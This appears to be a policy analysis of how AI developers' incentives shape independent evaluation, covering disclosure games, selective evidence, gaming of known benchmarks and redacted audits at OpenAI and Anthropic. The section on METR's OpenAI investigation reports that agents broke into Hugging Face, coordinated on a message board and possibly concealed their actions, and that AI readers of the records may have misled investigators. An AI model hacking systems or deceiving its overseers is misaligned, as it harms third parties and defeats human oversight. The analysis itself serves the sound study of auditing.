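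*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that after an accident, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury the investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It finds this in cyber insurance and expects the same in AI. Its suggested remedies include disclosure requirements, clearer liability rules, and anonymous incident reports to a government database.

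Reputation often works like a threshold too, for instance when customers buy only from developers they consider safe enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a party can generally gain from some test if its audience isn't already doing what the party wants and a slight change in beliefs wouldn't change what the audience does. A newcomer that customers don't yet trust is in this position, while an established company that they already trust has more to lose from a test.

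Even when the developer's payoff rises in a straight line with the evaluation, the evaluator's evidence can change how the developer behaves beforehand. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* models a worker who can raise a measured result through effort they would rather avoid, and whose wage equals the evaluation of their ability. The worker's effort is proportional to the weight the evaluator puts on the result. If ability and luck vary equally, this weight is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 if the evaluator also has an independent and equally good signal of ability, and rises to 2/3 if the evaluator instead has an equally noisy signal of luck. By analogy, a developer has less reason to inflate a test score if the auditor can also examine the model's internals, and more reason if the only other thing the auditor learns is how much luck affected the score.

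### Secrecy and accuracy

A developer may refuse access because it fears an accurate verdict, or because the evaluator would see its secrets. These refusals look the same to outsiders. But the harm from an accurate verdict depends on what the evaluator concludes, while the risk to the developer's secrets depends on what the evaluator has to see or publish to reach that conclusion.

Suppose a developer values accurate evaluation at 0.5 but would lose 0.6 from exposed secrets, so it refuses. If the evaluator can work inside the developer's systems and publish only a verdict, the loss from exposure may fall to 0.1, and the developer accepts. These safeguards would not persuade the developer with 80% sound models and a bar of 0.7, which loses 0.2 from a perfect test even if the test exposes no secrets. Offering confidential evaluation can therefore help to show whether a developer wants to protect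 secrets or avoid accuracy. A developer that still refuses after the evaluator has dealt with every secrecy problem it raised probably objects to the accuracy itself.

Illinois deals with the problem partly through redaction. Its law SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, each developer publishes a redacted copy of its report. Redaction protects secrets from the public but not from the auditor, whose access it doesn't limit. A company could also use it to hide unfavourable findings.

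### A developer that already knows

The curvature rule assumes that the developer is as uncertain about its model as the evaluator is. If the developer knows whether its model is sound, it no longer expects the evaluations to average to the prior. Under test A, when half of all models are sound, a sound model's evaluation averages 0.82 and a flawed model's averages 0.18.

This can easily outweigh the effect of the payoff's curvature. With the risk-averse payoff √ŷ, a developer gets 0.707 without a test. Test A raises this to 0.885 on average if the developer knows its model is sound and lowers it to 0.379 if it knows the model is flawed. With the convex payoff ŷ², test A still lowers the payoff of a developer with a flawed model from 0.25 to 0.09. These figures are for an evaluator that draws no conclusion from the developer's attitude to the test.

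A developer that merely suspects a flaw may want to do more testing itself but have others do less. Poggi and Strulovici found that firms with a higher initial estimate of the risk gather more evidence before they launch. A firm that knew its product was safe would launch immediately, so gathering evidence helps only if there is a flaw to find. This result depends on the regulator penalising the firm only when damage occurs. If test results alone could also lead to a penalty, a firm that suspected a flaw might prefer not to test for it.

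### How developers behave

There is little direct evidence about the payoff curves of AI developers. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model AI laboratories as risk-averse, but they assume this and don't measure it. They ask how much weight a benchmark should give each test question if laboratories respond by working on whatever raises their score. With one question, the best weight is

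v = xw/(x + rs),

where w is the social value of improvement, x is how easily effort produces it, s is the variance of the noise in the score, and r is the laboratory's risk aversion. If w, x and r are all 1, the weight is 1 for a score without noise and 0.5 for a score with a noise variance of 1.

Risk-averse laboratories want precise measurement in this model, whereas in the wage example risk aversion made a person want an ignorant evaluator. The results differ because the evaluator in the wage example corrects for noise, and nobody does so in this model. Suppose a model's quality and the noise in its score are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The raw score has a variance of 2, and removing the noise reduces this to 1. An evaluator who allows for the noise gives the score only half weight, so the evaluations have a variance of 0.5, and removing the noise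 raises this to 1. A risk-averse laboratory should therefore want more accuracy if customers read the raw score on a leaderboard, and less if a careful auditor adjusts the score for noise.

Social media provides the clearest recent example of how knowledge can hurt the company that holds it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $3 million to a woman who had sued Meta and YouTube over addictive features, and a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect minors and misleading the public (Harvard Gazette, 2026). *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Currier, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Meta had hired social scientists to study its effects on users, and that their work became a liability at the trials. A former executive testified that the findings seemed to contradict Meta's public statements.

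The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a growing concern that companies will cut back sensitive research or restrict access to internal data. The verdicts against Meta give companies a reason to do this, but they don't show that AI developers have done it. Meta also lost partly because it misled the public, which a company can avoid by publishing what it finds.

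AI companies' positions on legislation are hard to interpret. OpenAI supported the liability shield in SB 3444, but it also endorsed SB 315, which requires audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company that expects to pass its audits and fears lawsuits might support both bills, and so might one that mainly wants the same rules for all its competitors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 315 and private parties cannot sue under it, which limits the legal risk of a bad audit under that law. Large developers will have to accept an auditor when the audits start in 2028. The access they offer beyond the legal minimum should then reveal more about their preferences than their support for a bill does.

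## Who chooses what the evaluator sees

A developer that agrees to an audit may still decide which evidence the auditor gets. Alternatively, the auditor can ask for whatever seems most relevant, or a rule fixed in advance can give every auditor the same kinds of evidence.

Suppose a model has taken 200 safety tests and passed 120 of them, and the auditor has time to study only ten results closely.

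| How the ten results are chosen | What the auditor probably sees |
|---|---|
| The developer picks them | Ten passes |
| A rule names ten tests, published before training | Ten passes, if the developer trained the model for those tests |
| A rule requires a random draw after training | About six passes, and ten passes only 0.5% of the time |
| The auditor follows up clues | More failures than in a random draw, if the clues are good |

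If the developer chooses which test results to show, ten passes show only that the model passed at least ten tests. A published list of tests prevents this selection and makes models easy to compare, but the developer then knows what to train for. An auditor who chooses the tests can do better than a random draw, but only if they have some idea of where to look.

### When silence is bad news

If the developer can withhold evidence but not falsify it, an evaluator can learn something from what is missing. Paul Milgrom analysed this in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), using the example of a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does.

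Suppose developers each have a test result from 1 to 5, with all five equally likely, and each wants the highest possible evaluation. If no developer showed its result, the evaluator would assume the average, 3. Developers with a 4 or 5 therefore show theirs. Silence now means a result of 1 to 3, which averages 2, so developers with a 3 also show theirs. Silence then means a 1 or 2, so developers with a 2 are better off showing theirs. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, so the evaluator can infer that any silent developer has a 1.

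This reasoning fails in several situations:

- **The evaluator doesn't know whether a result exists.** Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove it. Silence then leads to an evaluation of about 2.6, and developers with a 1 or 2 can hide among those without a result.
- **Showing the result is costly.** If it reveals secrets worth 1.2 points to the developer, one with a 2 won't show it just to avoid an evaluation of 1.
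- **The evaluator takes silence at face value.** They continue to assume a 3 when they see nothing, so the average evaluation is 3.6 although the average result is 3.
- **The evaluator expects omissions.** If a developer may show only ten of 200 results, the absence of any particular one means little.

If developers must register their tests before running them, outsiders can know whether a result exists. This rule doesn't help if a developer has a good reason for secrecy. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Outsiders could see that a test was missing, but they couldn't tell from the refusal alone whether the company feared the result or had some other objection.

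### A disclosure game with unfamiliar facts

In their main model, Iakovlev and Liang assume that the evaluator takes the chosen covariates at face value. They also study a *disclosure game*, in which the person chooses which nonstandard covariates to reveal and the evaluator considers why the person chose those ones.

Suppose the type is +1 if the first of two covariates is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the second covariate is irrelevant. A developer that knows this can show the evaluator one covariate or none. If the first is 1, the developer shows it and gets an evaluation of +1. If it is 0, the developer shows the second or nothing, and an evaluator who doesn't consider why gives an evaluation of 0. The average evaluation is then 0.5, although the average type is 0. An evaluator who knows the developer's strategy gives −1 whenever the first covariate isn't shown, and is always right.

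In Iakovlev and Liang's game, the person doesn't know how covariates relate to the type, so they can't be sure which facts to hide. Iakovlev and Liang report that their main results extend to this game. With enough covariates, the person should therefore expect to gain almost nothing by choosing what to reveal, whether the evaluator is trusting or suspicious.

This is reassuring about evidence nobody knows how to interpret, such as the activation of an arbitrary unit inside a model, but less so about a record showing that the training data contained the test questions. A developer knows such a record is bad news, so the evaluator needs Milgrom's kind of suspicion and must also know that such records normally exist.

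### How developers respond to a known target

Developers can also change the facts themselves if they know in advance where the evaluator will look. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an audit in which a trusted service publishes statistics about several kinds of harm. The service garbles each statistic by adding noise, to protect the people in the data. A fixed *privacy budget* limits how much the statistics can reveal about any person, so the auditor can make one statistic more precise only by making others noisier. The auditor also decides how much effort to put into following up each one.

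The developer sees this plan before deciding how much work to put into reducing each harm. It minimises the cost of that work plus the remaining harms, each weighted by how closely the auditor watches it. It therefore works hardest on the harms the auditor watches most.

In Burnat and Davidson's example, three harms each start at 1, but society considers the first harm three times as important as each of the others. The table shows how much of each harm remains.

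| Auditor's plan | First harm | Second harm | Third harm | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to all three | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.19 |
| Most attention to the first | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.97 |

Concentrating on the first harm lowers the weighted total by about 5%, but the unweighted total rises from 2.51 to 2.59 because the developer does less about the other two. The plan is therefore better only if the weights are right. If the auditor has misjudged which harm matters most, the developer will neglect a more important harm.

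Burnat and Davidson find that the developer's response can help or hurt. They prove that uneven attention makes things worse when two harms are otherwise identical and the less visible one counts at least as much in their measure. They also propose a method for improving an auditor's plan step by step. In preliminary simulations, it reduced their measure of poorly observed harm by 5% to 14% when all harms had equal weight, and by 20% to 44% when the weights differed. They don't claim that anyone audits AI this way yet.

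A similar problem arises when a benchmark covers only some of the abilities that matter. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues consider a developer that knows which kinds of task an evaluator will test. Even if the questions are secret, the developer can train the model for those tasks and neglect others, such as an aspect of safety the evaluator hasn't thought of. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator doesn't know all the tasks that matter, no fixed, published selection of tasks can guarantee that the developer builds the best model for society.

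### Unpredictable inspection

Truong and colleagues' solution is to test the model on a task drawn at random from a private list. A developer that doesn't know the list does best by training for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to be on the list. This can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, if the developer believes the evaluator might know them. If the developer's beliefs match how much each task matters to society, the developer builds the best model for society.

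The main drawback is that one random task gives a noisy score. Averaging k tasks reduces the variance to roughly 1/k of that, but also shows the developer more of the list each time. Truong and colleagues give an upper bound on the resulting loss after t rounds,

4B × kt/(kt + N),

where N is the total number of tasks and B is the largest difference in performance between any two models on any task. Since the loss can't exceed B anyway, the bound is no longer useful once the developer has seen about a third as many tasks as there are in total. With 1,000 tasks, this takes 33 rounds of ten tasks or 333 rounds of one. Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep adding new kinds of task, using feedback from outside, because fresh questions of the old kinds don't solve the problem.

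Random inspection works less well for a specific, serious flaw. An auditor who draws ten facts at random from 200 has only a 5% chance of finding any given one. At that rate, a developer has a financial reason to fix a flaw only if the penalty for a discovered flaw is more than 20 times the cost of fixing it. In the previous section, caps on liability limited the penalty, and a developer might not know about the flaw. Broader inspection raises the chance of discovery but costs more.

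A sensible compromise is for the auditor to inspect a random sample and then investigate anything suspicious, without announcing in advance what that might be. The random sample gives the developer a reason to work on everything, and the follow-up lets the auditor use what they know about this particular model. This requires the developer to give the auditor access to more than the auditor will inspect.

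### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published two reports that show how such choices work in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes METR's investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

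They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the other, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the incident. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

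The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Records chosen this way can show how the attack worked, but they are poor evidence of how many agents stayed out of it. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board where the agents had organised themselves. It supplied 1,196 records, some of which the investigators already had. METR reports that both return visits substantially improved its understanding.

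To check this selection, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched their records for the agents that had written them. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because some records were incomplete, they could see only a little over 90% of that activity. Other auditors could use the same method when a developer selects the evidence, provided they have a second source to compare it with. Here the second source also came from OpenAI, and METR couldn't rule out that agents had altered it, though it considered this unlikely.

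Even with the right records, the investigators couldn't read them all, because many were millions of tokens long. They relied on AI agents to find the important passages, so an AI model chose much of what the human evaluators saw. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident. METR found that the agents doing the reading often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled the investigators.

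OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others, and states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from what METR discloses in the report. METR also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

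According to The Decoder, METR thinks that for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators had nearly complete records and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they did not have access to the main model or the training data.

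### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time for its next major assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

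Readers can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among what METR saw but couldn't describe.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on that information. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists, which removes one of the obstacles to Milgrom's reasoning. But they still can't treat the redactions as a sign of bad news, because Anthropic gave another reason for them, saying that the information could help other AI developers advance faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

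Anthropic also limited what METR itself could learn. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. When evidence is redacted, at least one outsider has seen it, but nobody outside the company can say what this check would have found.

### What the public loses through redaction

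METR wrote its public report from what its staff had seen, and the redactions only removed detail, so the report is a garbling of METR's evidence. By Blackwell's theorem, nobody can make better decisions of any kind with the public report than with everything METR saw. METR also knows what Anthropic redacted, so it has any extra information that the choice of redactions might reveal.

How much the public loses from a redaction depends on what is still published. In the earlier example of the contaminated safety test, a model that passes has a 0.9 chance of being sound if its training data was clean and about a 0.17 chance if it wasn't. Suppose the developer redacts the training record. If the public sees only that the model passed, the best estimate it can make of the chance that the model is sound is 0.625. If the evaluator may also publish their own evaluation, the public learns whether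 the chance is 0.9 or 0.17, and loses nothing relevant to whether the model has the flaw.

This works only if readers trust the evaluator. They can't check the reasoning for mistakes, and they may not know how to combine the evaluation with their own evidence. For instance, a reader who has learned from another source that the record is unreliable can't correct the evaluation without knowing that it relied on the record. A single number also leaves out more of what the evaluator believes when the question isn't a simple yes or no.

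A company's own summary can leave out more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

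The public statement is true of both 1.1 and 1.97, so it doesn't help a reader who would act at 1.5. It also misleads a reader who would act at 2, because it omits the company's doubts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) restored some of what was missing. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could learn this only because an outsider had read both versions and was free to disagree.

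### How much access, and on whose terms

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient, mainly because it let auditors see too little. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* and Charnock and colleagues' paper on external access proposed that the access an auditor needs depends on how much assurance the audit is meant to provide. This is a better basis for an agreement than demanding full access for every audit. But it leaves open who picks the evidence within each level of access, and an auditor with permission to see internal documents may still depend on the developer to find them.

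Embedded evaluation gives more of this choice to the evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. An evaluator with internal tools can look for evidence without first telling the developer what they want, which the investigators at OpenAI couldn't do. The EconoTimes article also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

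Anthropic argues for keeping some information confidential because it could help malicious actors or, like details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. These are strong reasons against publishing everything, but not against showing the evaluator more. They also don't explain why the company alone should decide what to redact. An independent referee could judge whether a passage would help a competitor or an attacker.

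The law gives regulators more say over what evidence they see than it gives private evaluators. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The accompanying code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators only "appropriate" access. In Illinois, the public will see only redacted copies of the audits that SB 315 requires, and so will have less information than the auditors had.

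A government body could also see the evidence in confidence. In late November 2026, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but doesn't rule out sharing it with a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. If Anthropic agrees, the committee can check METR's reasoning without revealing the figures to the company's competitors, though the public will have to trust the committee as well as METR.
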